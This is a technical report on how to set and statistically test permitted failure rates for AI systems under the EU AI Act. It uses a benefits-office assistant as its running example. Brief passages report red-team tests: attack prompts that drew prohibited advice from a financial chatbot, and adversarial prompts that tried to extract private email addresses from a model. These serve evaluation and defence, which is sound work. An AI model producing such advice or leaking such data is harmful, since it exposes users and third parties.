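The budget shows that a single percentage can hide decisions about who bears the errors. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four such decisions behind any claim that a system is accurate enough under the AI Act. It calls these decisions "techno-normative" because each combines a technical step with a judgement about which errors matter. Its running example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles.

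The provider has to select a metric. One melanoma app advertised an accuracy of 99.8%. If two people in a thousand have melanoma, a program that clears everyone is also right 99.8% of the time, but it finds no cancers. Its recall, the share of actual melanomas it finds, would be zero. The same problem arises at the benefits office. If only 1% of claims are over the income ceiling, an assistant that never checks income will err for that reason on just 1% of all claims, but on every claim over the ceiling. A limit on major failures may therefore need to apply to claims over the ceiling rather than to all claims.

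A provider that uses several metrics must decide how to balance them. Precision is the share of the software's alarms that turn out to be melanoma, and the widely used F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A tool with 90% recall and 50% precision has the same F1 score, 0.64, as one with 50% recall and 90% precision, although the second misses five times as many cancers. A provider can instead multiply one kind of error by a weight, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this assumes a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service can be compared on one scale. Reporting the metrics separately is more transparent, but the provider must still make that judgement when it sets a threshold for each.

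Choosing the test data also requires judgement, because the data determine which groups' failures the test can detect. Developers often match a test set to the population in sex, ethnicity and age, one property at a time. A set can match on each property and still contain hardly any Black women, so the test can miss a high failure rate among them. Including several photographs of one patient raises a further difficulty, because the result should predict how the software performs on new patients, not on new photographs of patients already in the data.

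The remaining step is to set the threshold, which depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly examination of high-risk patients should perform better than dermatologists, while software that only supplements a family doctor's judgement could perform less well. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across the Act's many high-risk uses, and hope that documentation will help instead. The Act already requires providers to list their metrics, justify them and state the accuracy for relevant groups. An inspector could use this information to understand a threshold, but not to determine whether 0.5% or 5% was the right one.

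### Deriving the rate from a risk analysis

One way to set the permitted failure rate is to work backwards from the harm. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticised the draft AI Act for mandating documents without testable quality requirements. They argue that a risk analysis in conventional engineering takes the likelihood of a failure as given, whereas developers of a trained model choose a target likelihood and then have to meet it. In their view, these targets are the minimum performance requirements for the test.

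The paper contains no worked example, so this report supplies one. Suppose the benefits office decides that wrongful delays should lead to no more than six eviction notices a year. It handles 240,000 claims a year, caseworkers catch half of the assistant's wrongful requests for documents, and one in ten of the remaining delays leads to a notice. The permitted rate of wrongful requests is then 6 ÷ (240,000 × 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.05%, which is the limit for critical failures in the table above.

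Anyone who disagrees with the 0.05% limit can see which assumption to challenge. If caseworkers catch only a fifth of the wrongful requests, the limit has to fall to about 0.03%. Such assumptions are often guesses, particularly those about how carefully people check a machine's work. The figure of six eviction notices also has to come from outside the analysis. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that setting the requirements is delicate and involves ethics as well as safety, but they don't explain who should make the final decision.

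### A rate set by a public authority

Levy and Perl divide certification into two stages. In the first, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies, such as the variations in phrasing and formatting that users will produce, and publishes both before testing begins. In the second, the developer runs a statistical test that yields an upper bound on the true failure rate, and the system passes only if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit. After a significant update, the developer tests again against the same limit and range.

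The separation holds competing providers to the same limit and prevents them from adjusting it after seeing how their own systems perform. It also lets people affected by a system challenge the limit without understanding the test. Levy and Perl compare the limit to a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents that society tolerates in exchange for mobility.

Their second stage is less convincing. It relies on a method called RoMA, which slightly alters an input many times, records how strongly the network favours the best wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to these scores to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. When the alterations are random typing errors in a language model's input text, the scores often don't follow a normal distribution. The formal guarantee then no longer holds, although in one exhaustive check the estimates still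 came within 0.2 percentage points of the true values. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores fit, but this would let the measuring method influence a range that the authority is supposed to choose on public grounds.

The whole-system version of the method also starts from inputs that the network already classifies correctly, and measures how often small changes make a correct answer wrong. An assistant that is wrong on 5% of claims could therefore get a perfect result if adding typing errors never changed its answers.

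Levy and Perl report no measurements for the braking example, in which they compare aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours with a failure rate per altered image. The two rates are not interchangeable, because a camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour.

The first stage is still possible, because an authority could fix p₀ and leave the developer to use an ordinary sampling plan. The practical obstacle is the number of limits the authority would need to set, since benefit claims, job applications, exam marking and many other uses each have several kinds of failure. Levy and Perl insist that the process must be legitimate but leave its design to others.

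### A rate declared by the provider

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, let the provider set the number but force it to show how. Their software checks a system automatically before each release. For resistance to attacks, such as prompts that try to extract forbidden advice, the minimum pass rate is:

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

The baseline is the pass rate the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and δ is the largest drop the provider will tolerate. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If the provider claimed 97%, tolerates a drop of 2 points and faces a floor of 90%, the system must pass 95% of the tests, so the permitted failure rate is 5%. The software stores all three inputs with their sources so that an assessor can dispute them.

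In a trial on a financial advice chatbot, 8% of 200 attacks produced prohibited advice, which was above the permitted rate. The formula bases the required pass rate on the provider's own claim, so only the floor constrains providers that claim little. A provider that claimed 91%, for example, would need to pass just 90% of the tests. A benchmark of general language tasks is a poor source for a floor on benefit claims, and the European drafts don't offer one. Like the pass rule in DIS 24029-3, the check uses no confidence bound.

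### A rate matched to a baseline

Where people already do the work, their failure rate is a natural comparison. Failing to find a difference between the assistant and caseworkers does not show that the assistant is "no worse". If caseworkers make two mistakes in 50 claims and the assistant makes five in 50, an ordinary significance test finds no clear difference because the samples are so small.

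A non-inferiority test, a method common in drug trials, requires evidence that the new system is not unacceptably worse than the baseline. The tester fixes a margin in advance, which is the largest tolerable increase in the failure rate. The system passes only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate minus the baseline's is below that margin.

Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point, and caseworkers and the assistant each handle a separate random sample of 2,000 claims. The caseworkers get 60 wrong (3%) and the assistant gets 64 wrong (3.2%). The difference is 0.2 points, but its 95% upper bound is about 1.1 points, so the assistant fails. With 4,000 claims each and the same failure rates, the bound would be about 0.8 points and the assistant would pass.

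The margin, like p₀, is a value judgement, although it may be easier to discuss because people can relate it to a service they know. The choice of baseline is also a value judgement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the standard should be the average human or the best one. If caseworkers' failure rates range from 1% to 6%, this choice matters more than the margin. They also point out that it may be reasonable to require a system to beat the human standard if people find its decisions harder to contest.

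A further weakness is that nobody may have checked whether the baseline was good enough. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that developers often compare AI systems with human or automated predecessors that were never formally certified. Accepting a system as "no worse than baseline" then means accepting whatever was wrong with the old service. Repeated comparisons can make matters worse. If each new version of the assistant need only be within 1 percentage point of the one before, five updates could take the failure rate from 3% to 8%. Keeping the original caseworkers' rate as the reference prevents this, but no such rate exists for a service that no one has performed before.

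These methods work better together than alone. An authority could set a ceiling on the rate of the worst failures and require the provider to justify a lower rate from its own risk analysis. Where caseworkers already do better than the ceiling, a non-inferiority test could prevent the new system from lowering the standard. Every combination still requires someone to choose at least one number based on what they find tolerable.

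### Whether rights can have a failure rate

Some critics object to setting a permitted failure rate where fundamental rights are at stake. They argue that each claimant has a right to fair treatment, so 999 correct decisions about other people do not make up for one wrong decision. An essay on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls the AI Act's acceptance of residual risk "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Gasiola and colleagues cite legal scholars who doubt that anyone can measure harm to a fundamental right at all.

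Gasiola and colleagues reply that the law already makes comparisons of this kind. Courts assess how serious an interference with a right is when they decide whether it is proportionate, and an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Setting a permitted failure rate requires less than awarding damages does, because it limits how often a violation may occur without putting a price on it.

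Levy and Perl give a more fundamental reply. The speed limit in their example implies a number of deaths whether or not anyone states it, and they describe setting a rate for an AI system as "explicit rather than implicit, and therefore more honest". If the benefits office refuses on principle to name a permitted rate, its assistant still has a failure rate, as do the caseworkers it replaces. At 2%, the assistant would make 400 wrong recommendations a month, and nobody would have decided that 400 was acceptable or have grounds to stop the system at 800.

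I find no good answer to this in the objection as it stands, but the reply has limits.

It holds for ordinary mistakes, which any system or caseworker will sometimes make, but it is weaker for harms that depend on who suffers them or on what the system is for.

Suppose the 20 wrong recommendations that a 0.1% rate produces each month all go to the 400 claimants who use an interpreter. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but the rate for that group is 5%. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, argues that systematic discrimination would probably be an unacceptable residual risk because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. Whether such a harm is acceptable therefore depends on legal standards as well as the rate, and a low overall rate is not enough to justify it. Testers can detect the pattern if they report results by group.

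Accuracy also does not matter where the law forbids a system's purpose. Except for medical or security reasons, the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, even if their inferences are always correct.

Legislators tried to avoid naming a tolerable level of harm. The draft Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) considered this standard unworkable, especially if read narrowly. Almost any system could be made a little safer at enormous expense, so the standard sets no point at which a provider may stop. The final Act instead requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Teichmann interprets this using the safety-engineering principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a provider must keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it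 is worth.

That principle can usefully supplement a permitted rate. A provider whose assistant fails on 0.04% of claims has met a limit of 0.05%, and the limit gives it no reason to improve, even if a cheap change would halve the failures. A duty to make such changes would keep providers from treating the limit as a target.

Stating a rate also creates a danger, because a certified failure rate might become a benchmark in court, as Levy and Perl suggest. A provider could then argue that a particular mistake was within its allowance. The benefits office should use the permitted rate only to decide whether the assistant may go into service. A claimant who receives a wrong decision should have the same right to a correction and an appeal whether or not the assistant passed its test.

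## Sample sizes, acceptance numbers and confidence bounds

Testing a system against a permitted failure rate requires choosing how many cases to run and how many failures to allow. The parties can calculate both numbers once they agree on the consumer's risk β, the probability of accepting a system whose true failure rate equals the permitted rate. The calculations below assume that the test cases are independent and that the scorer makes no mistakes.

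### Plans that allow no failures

Suppose the benefits assistant's true failure rate is exactly at the limit p₀. One recommendation is then acceptable with probability 1 − p₀, and n recommendations in a row are all acceptable with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. If the tester accepts the assistant only when nothing fails, this second probability is the consumer's risk. Keeping it at or below β requires

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p₀)

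where ln is the natural logarithm. For a limit of 1% and a consumer's risk of 5% (95% confidence), the right-hand side is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 cases. For a limit of 0.1% the answer is 2,995. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) arrives at the same figure for software that flags AI-written text, where a failure is a false alarm about a human author.

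When p₀ is small, n is roughly 3/p₀, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p₀) is close to −p₀. This "rule of three" also gives a confidence bound when a test finds no failures. If 600 claims produce no failures, the 95% confidence bound on the true failure rate is about 3/600, or 0.5%. Food inspectors use rounded versions of the same calculation. According to FAO's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, which supports the international food standards known as Codex, 60 items without a defect justify the claim that no more than 5% of a lot is defective. A 2% limit requires 150 items without a defect, and a 1% limit requires 300.

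Under a zero-failure plan, the office's three invented limits require 99 claims for minor failures (3%), 598 for major ones (0.5%) and 5,990 for critical ones (0.05%). The same claims can be used to test all three classes, so the critical limit determines the size of the whole test. The number required does not depend on the office's workload. For a 1% limit, 299 claims are enough whether the assistant will handle 20,000 claims a month or two million.

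Even a zero-failure plan accepts systems that sometimes fail, if no failures turn up in the sample. FAO attributes the popularity of these plans partly to a belief that any other plan knowingly accepts defective goods.

### The chance of passing at each true failure rate

A zero-failure plan can also reject very good systems. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the permitted 1%, it gets through 299 claims without a failure only 55% of the time. Allowing a few failures in a longer test helps. For a plan that tests n cases and allows c failures, the chance of acceptance at a true rate p is the binomial sum

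P(accept) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to c

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. Plotted against p, this is the plan's operating characteristic curve. To design a plan, the tester picks c and increases n until the curve falls to 5% at the limit. For a limit of 1%, the first four plans are:

| Plan | Accepted at 0.1% | at 0.2% | at 0.5% | at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
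| n = 299, c = 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| n = 473, c = 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% | 5% |
| n = 628, c = 2 | 97% | 87% | 39% | 5% |
| n = 773, c = 3 | 99% | 93% | 46% | 5% |

All four plans protect claimants equally well at the limit. The extra 474 cases in the last plan mainly benefit the provider, whose risk of having a good system (one with a true rate of 0.2%) rejected falls from 45% to 7%. An authority could therefore fix p₀ and β and let each provider choose a plan from the list, as long as the provider chooses before seeing any results.

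The zero-failure (c = 0) plans in ISO 2859-1 have the same weakness. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* calculates that they reject 11% to 13% of lots at the quality level they are supposed to accept, although the intended producer's risk is 5%.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on how close the good level is to the limit. FAO gives the example of a customer who can use milk powder if no more than 20% of it is discoloured. With a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%, the plan needs 38 samples if the good level is 5%, 109 if it is 10%, and 500 if it is 15%. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% and a limit of 1% is similar to the middle case, because its rate is also half the limit. To hold both risks at 5%, its provider would need roughly 3,100 claims and an acceptance number of 22, and might spend less by improving the assistant.

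A provider also has to allow for a second test by an authority. If both apply the 299-case plan to an assistant with a true rate of 0.2%, the assistant has about a 25% chance of passing the provider's test and then failing the authority's. FAO shows that this chance cannot exceed 25%, whichever plan they both use, and suggests that producers use a stricter plan than inspectors.

### The exact confidence bound

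A sampling plan returns only a pass or a fail. To report how high the failure rate might be, testers can calculate an upper confidence bound with a method published by Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson in 1934. Suppose the assistant fails on 2 of 500 claims, an observed rate of 0.4%. The tester takes a possible true rate and works out how likely it would be to produce a result this good, meaning two failures or fewer:

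| Possible true rate | Chance of 2 or fewer failures in 500 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 54% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 1.25% | 5% |
| 1.5% | 2% |

The chance of getting the observed result falls as the assumed rate rises. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which that chance reaches 5%, here about 1.25%.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the method works. The bound falls below the true failure rate only if there are so few failures that the true rate would produce that number or fewer less than 5% of the time. By definition, this happens at most 5% of the time. The proof uses no approximation, so it holds for 10 cases as well as for 10,000. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) adds that the method is slightly cautious, because failures come in whole numbers and the chance of setting the bound too low is therefore rarely exactly 5%.

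Software usually computes the bound as a quantile of a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. For x failures in n cases, the bound is the 95% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). *RubricWorld* (2026) points out that the beta distribution is used here only to calculate the bound and does not represent prior beliefs about the failure rate.

For a fixed sample size, setting a limit on the upper confidence bound is equivalent to setting a limit on the number of failures. Three failures in 773 cases give a 95% upper bound just under 1%, and four give a bound above it, so "accept if the bound is at most 1%" means "accept if there are no more than three failures". Reporting the bound lets readers who would have chosen a different limit apply their own. The 95% describes how often the method is right over many tests. A bound of 1.25%, for example, does not mean there is a 95% chance that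 the assistant's failure rate is below 1.25%.

### Where the usual approximation breaks down

Many evaluations of language models use a simpler interval. It assumes that the observed rate follows a normal distribution around the true one, and its one-sided 95% bound is

p̂ + 1.645 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate. For 2 failures in 500 this gives 0.86%, well below the exact 1.25%. With a limit of 1%, the approximation would pass the assistant and the exact bound would fail it. The table above shows what the error costs. A system at the limit has a 12% chance of two or fewer failures, so the rule has a consumer's risk of 12% while claiming 5%.

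If no case fails, the formula gives an upper bound of zero on the failure rate, even if the tester ran only ten cases. The bootstrap, another popular method, draws thousands of new samples from the test results and measures how much the failure rate varies between them. It also gives a bound of zero, because samples drawn from results without failures contain none either.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often confidence intervals based on the normal approximation contain the true value. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation.) They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing the true accuracy at random between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. They consider the approximation adequate for benchmarks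 with thousands of questions. For rare failures, it can be too optimistic even at that size, because its accuracy depends more on the number of failures than on the number of cases. With 3 failures in 3,000 cases, the approximate upper bound on the failure rate is 0.19% and the exact one is 0.26%.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the approximate Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval to the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which is wider than necessary on average. That is good advice for comparing models, but an acceptance criterion is meant to cap a particular risk. At a limit of 1%, a plan based on the one-sided Wilson bound would accept a system after 268 cases without a failure, which gives a consumer's risk of 6.8%. If the criterion has to keep that risk to 5%, the exact method is worth the 31 extra cases it requires.

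### Stopping early

A tester can safely stop at the fourth failure without running all 773 cases, because the assistant can no longer pass. Accepting early is riskier. Suppose the tester checks the results after 299, 473, 628 and 773 cases, and accepts as soon as the number of failures satisfies the plan for that size. Each plan alone has a consumer's risk of 5%, but together they accept a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit about 11% of the time, because it has four chances to pass.

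Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test avoids this problem. The tester names two rates, here the 1% limit and a good level of 0.2%, and keeps a running score of which one explains the results better. A failure is five times as likely at 1% as at 0.2%, so it adds ln 5, or 1.61. An acceptable recommendation is very slightly less likely at 1%, so it subtracts 0.008. Testing stops when the score crosses one of two lines:

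- accept at or below ln(β / (1 − α))
- reject at or above ln((1 − β) / α)

With a β of 5% and an α of 7%, roughly the risks of the 773-case plan, the acceptance line is at −2.92 and the rejection line is at 2.61. An assistant with no failures passes after 364 claims. Each failure delays acceptance by about 200 claims, and a second failure within the first 77 claims leads to rejection.

This test saves claims mostly on good systems. If the true rate is 0.2%, it takes about 560 claims on average instead of 773. If the true rate is 1%, it takes about 350, but a tester using the fixed plan could stop at the fourth failure, after about 390 claims on average.

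Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same or lower risks needs fewer cases on average at either of the two named rates. However, the formulas for the lines are approximate. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) traces the inaccuracy to overshoot, the distance by which the score jumps past a line. One failure moves the assistant's score by 1.61, so the overshoot at the rejection line is often large. Overshoot makes the actual producer's risk about 4% instead of 7% and leaves the consumer's risk just over 5%. A strict criterion would need a slightly lower acceptance line.

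*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, applies Wald's sequential test with a 90% success rate counted as good and 80% as bad. FAO's second milk powder plan uses the same rates and risks, so a fixed test needs 109 trials in both cases. In the framework's worked example, the sequential test takes an average of 52 trials for a good agent and 34 for a bad one, but the framework's formulas give about 54 for both, which is about half the fixed number. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds a similar ratio under stricter error limits. At the smaller of its two margins, a fixed test needs about 1.85 times as many trials as Wald's lower bound on the sequential average.

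The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how long the test will run. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) concludes that the savings often outweigh the extra computation, which for the assistant is one addition per claim. Planning is harder, because the assistant may by chance still be between the pass and fail lines after 773 claims, and the provider may have booked caseworkers to score no more than that. The criterion should therefore set a maximum number of cases and state what happens if the test reaches it.

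### Plans that use prior knowledge

A conformance-probability plan directly limits the chance that a system that passed is bad, which is the figure buyers most want to know. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes about the failure rate before the test. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* proposes finding the smallest sample size n at which a test without failures would make the system at least 95% likely to conform, then setting the acceptance number c to the largest number of failures that keeps this probability at or above 95%.

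In the paper's main example, the limit is a failure rate of 10%. A buyer with the prior Beta(1, 9), which has a mean failure rate of 10%, needs 20 cases without a failure. A more confident producer, with the prior Beta(1, 26) and a mean of 3.7%, needs 3. The zero-failure formula from the start of this section gives 29. The buyer and producer need fewer because a Beta(1, b) prior counts as b cases already passed, and 20 + 9 and 3 + 26 both equal 29.

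Suppose the provider of the benefits assistant uses an earlier version's record to argue for a Beta(1, 250) prior, which has a mean failure rate of 0.4%. For a limit of 1%, the test then needs 49 claims instead of 299. This saves the provider a lot of work if the new version resembles the old one. But if an update has raised the true failure rate to 1%, the assistant has a 61% chance of passing the shorter test.

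The same problem affects a shortcut in *AgentAssay* that starts Wald's test from a score based on earlier results. The test's error limits then hold only if those results came from the version being tested, or from one whose success rate differs by at most half the margin the test is meant to detect. The tester can hardly know whether this condition holds before testing the new version.

One safeguard is to let each side have its own prior. In the conformance-probability approach, the buyer proposes a plan based on the buyer's beliefs, and the producer can respond with evidence that fewer tests are enough. The buyer may refuse, particularly if the producer is unknown and has no inspection records. For AI systems, a certifier could also set a default prior as a matter of policy. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates as equally likely and requires 298 clean cases for a limit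 of 1%, one fewer than the classical plan. Any substantial reduction in test cases must therefore come from evidence about the system, which the certificate should state.

### Who bears the doubt

Once the results are in, there are three common ways to compare them with the limit. The tester can require the upper confidence bound to be below it, require only the estimate to be below it, or accept the system unless the lower confidence bound is above it. The lower bound is the mirror image of the upper one: it is the rate at which a result this bad would occur only 5% of the time. For 500 claims, a limit of 1% and 95% bounds, the rules work out as follows:

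| Rule for accepting | Failures allowed | Accepted at 0.2% | at 1% | at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound below the limit | 1 | 74% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Estimate below the limit | 4 | over 99% | 44% | 3% |
| Lower bound not above the limit | 9 | almost 100% | 97% | 46% |

Under the first rule, the provider bears the risk from statistical uncertainty and has to run more cases if it wants a good assistant to pass reliably. The third rule shifts that risk to claimants, since an assistant that fails twice as often as permitted still passes almost half the time, and would pass even more often in a smaller test. The middle rule is less neutral than it looks, because a system at the limit has roughly an even chance of passing, as it does under the draft DIS 24029-3.

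The third rule is reasonable when an authority wants to withdraw an assistant already in service or fine its provider, because the authority may then have to prove that the failure rate is too high. It should not be used to grant the first certificate, because a provider could satisfy it by testing very little. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower bound is zero when a sample contains no harmful outputs, and that raising it above zero can take an enormous number of samples if harm is rare.

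Results between the first and third rules, here two to nine failures, prove neither conformity nor non-conformity. *AgentAssay* calls such results inconclusive. In its example, an agent that must succeed in at least 85% of trials succeeds in 90% of those observed. The result is inconclusive after 50 and 100 trials and a pass after 200. This is sensible if the tester chose 200 trials at the outset, but a tester who keeps adding trials until the result is a pass reintroduces the problem of stopping early and needs a sequential method.

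### Two recent proposals

Two recent proposals apply confidence bounds to working AI systems, and their experiments show how much depends on the choice of method.

Lumos (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a programming language for writing statistical tests of language models. The tester describes possible situations as a network of elements, such as a car, a barrier and rain. The program picks elements at random, using weights the tester chooses, turns them into a prompt, and records whether the model's answer passes a separate judging function. Each run starts afresh so that the results are independent. For pass-or-fail results, Lumos computes a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval.

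They tested two small models that can read images, using simulated road scenes. Each test had 200 cases. The 95% intervals for the share of correct answers included:

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
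| Must the vehicle stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

The turn was always possible, so Qwen2-VL's errors in the rain were overly cautious. Llava's errors about stopping look more dangerous, since in one case its answer was to continue towards a barrier. A sample of 200 cases is more than enough to detect failure rates this high, but even 200 correct answers out of 200 would only show, at 95% confidence, that a system's failure rate is below about 1.5%.

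A second experiment used adversarial prompts to try to extract private email addresses. For each prompt, a program called Beaver calculated limits on the probability that the model would keep the address private, across all its possible answers. These results are fractions, so the Clopper-Pearson method does not apply. Chaudhary and colleagues instead used the empirical Bernstein method, which adds a margin to the average according to how much the values vary. Over ten tests of 50 prompts each, the bounds on the probability of a leak averaged 24% to 48% for the model Qwen-3 (4B). When they took one answer per prompt with the model's usual settings, the interval was only 1% to 6%.

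The first interval covers everything the model might write, and the second covers what it tends to write under one configuration. A provider might defend the lower figure if it can fix the settings, but not if it lets customers change them. The 24% is also a lower bound on the failure rate, so it is good evidence for rejecting a system. To accept one, an assessor would need the upper bound of 48% to be below the limit, which Lumos users set themselves.

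Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (SCFC), go further and turn the interval into a verdict. Their approach has four steps. The developer and its stakeholders set a minimum score, draw a sample that reflects the different kinds of case in use, compute a 95% interval by bootstrapping 1,000 times, and calculate a capability index:

index = (mean score − minimum score) / (mean score − lower end of interval)

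The index is above 1 when the lower end of the interval exceeds the minimum, so a pass mark of 1 amounts to the first of the three rules above. SCFC treats values below 1 as unacceptable and values above 2 as excellent.

The first trial tested a system that estimates free deck space on oil platforms from photographs. It had to be right for at least 70% of images, and was right for 35 out of 42, or 83%. The bootstrap interval ran from 71.4% to 92.9%, which gave an index of 1.12, and Albertini and colleagues concluded that the company could consider deploying the system. The exact two-sided 95% interval starts at 68.6%, which lowers the index to about 0.9, so the system fails. That interval allows a 2.5% risk of error on each side. An exact one-sided bound places the full 5% on the lower side, which raises the bound to 71.0%, and the system passes. A criterion of only "95% confidence" would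 let the parties argue for either result after the test.

The second trial tested a credit card fraud detector that had to catch at least 98% of frauds. It caught 8,951 out of 9,033, or 99.1%, and the reported interval of 98.55% to 99.67% gave an index of 1.98. That interval is almost three times as wide as a sample of 9,033 frauds would give. An exact calculation from the full count gives an index of about 5.

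The index also rises with the size of the test. If the deck system were tested on 168 images and again got 83% right, its interval would be about half as wide and its index would be above 2. The verdict would change from barely adequate to excellent without any change in the system. The manufacturing index that SCFC adapts divides by the variation between products, which does not shrink when inspectors measure more of them.

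Albertini and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners, two of whom were responsible for the systems in the trials. All four strongly agreed that bootstrapping was suitable, although it is the weakest step when a sample is small or failures are rare. If the deck system had been right on all 42 images, every bootstrap sample would have been perfect too, so the interval would have had no width and calculating the index would have required dividing by zero.

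## Failures too rare to observe in testing

To test its strictest limit, a failure rate of 0.05%, the benefits office needs 5,990 claims without a failure. That is a lot of work, but caseworkers can do it. Some systems need far lower limits, either because a single failure would be catastrophic or because people use them so often. If a chatbot answers a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million, it gives about one harmful answer a day.

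The best-known limit of this kind is aviation's, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If a criterion allowed one failure per billion cases (p₀ = 10⁻⁹) and required 99% confidence, a zero-failure plan would need about 4.6 billion independent cases. At 20,000 claims a month, the benefits office would take about 19,000 years to collect them.

Other bounds can require far more test cases than the zero-failure plan. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, has a chance of at most exp(−2nt²) of falling more than t below its true value. With a margin t of 10⁻⁹ and a 1% chance of error, n is ln 100 / (2t²), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which is 500 million times as many cases as the zero-failure plan needs. The bound is this loose because it must hold even for a failure rate of 50%, where results vary most, and does not account for how little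 they vary when failures are rare.

### Two arguments from 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot establish such low rates for ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. This requires an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years, and running 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years. Either test would produce one failure, which is too few to estimate a rate with any precision.

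Systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly in a test are an exception. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same limit requires about 1.3 years of testing. In practice, systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and someone still has to check whether each answer is right.

Developers can also try to extrapolate from their own debugging with a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failure rate as it falls with each repair and predicts the rate after the latest one. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the flight system's limit, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

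Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging improves reliability more and more slowly. It tends to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to appear and its removal helps less. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it didn't. This difficulty is probably worse for language models, because further training to remove one fault changes weights that also produce all the other answers.

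A very low limit can still be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later observed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and the method of recognising a correct output then matter more than the number of cases. A billion simulated claims are of little use if the program that scores them overlooks the failure. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed minimums that others had attributed to them, such as 10⁻⁴, because the lowest failure rate that anyone can support depends on the system and the evidence.

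### Estimating a rate from the model's scores

A failure count records only whether each test case failed. Many systems also produce a score that indicates how close each case came to failing. A tester who knows how these scores are distributed can estimate the rate of failures that never occurred in the test.

Levy and Perl propose RoMA for certification. Levy and Katz (2021) developed the method for image classifiers, which give every possible label a confidence score. RoMA makes about 1,000 randomly altered copies of an image and records the highest score the classifier gives to a wrong label on each copy. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores to estimate how often they would exceed a chosen danger level. In one example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The danger level of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of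 altered copies should exceed it.

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, the danger level has to be six standard deviations above the mean score. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is typically only a little over three standard deviations above the mean, so the test provides no data near the danger level. Even so, if the distribution really is normal, an estimate of 10⁻⁹ from 1,000 copies has a 95% upper bound of only about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

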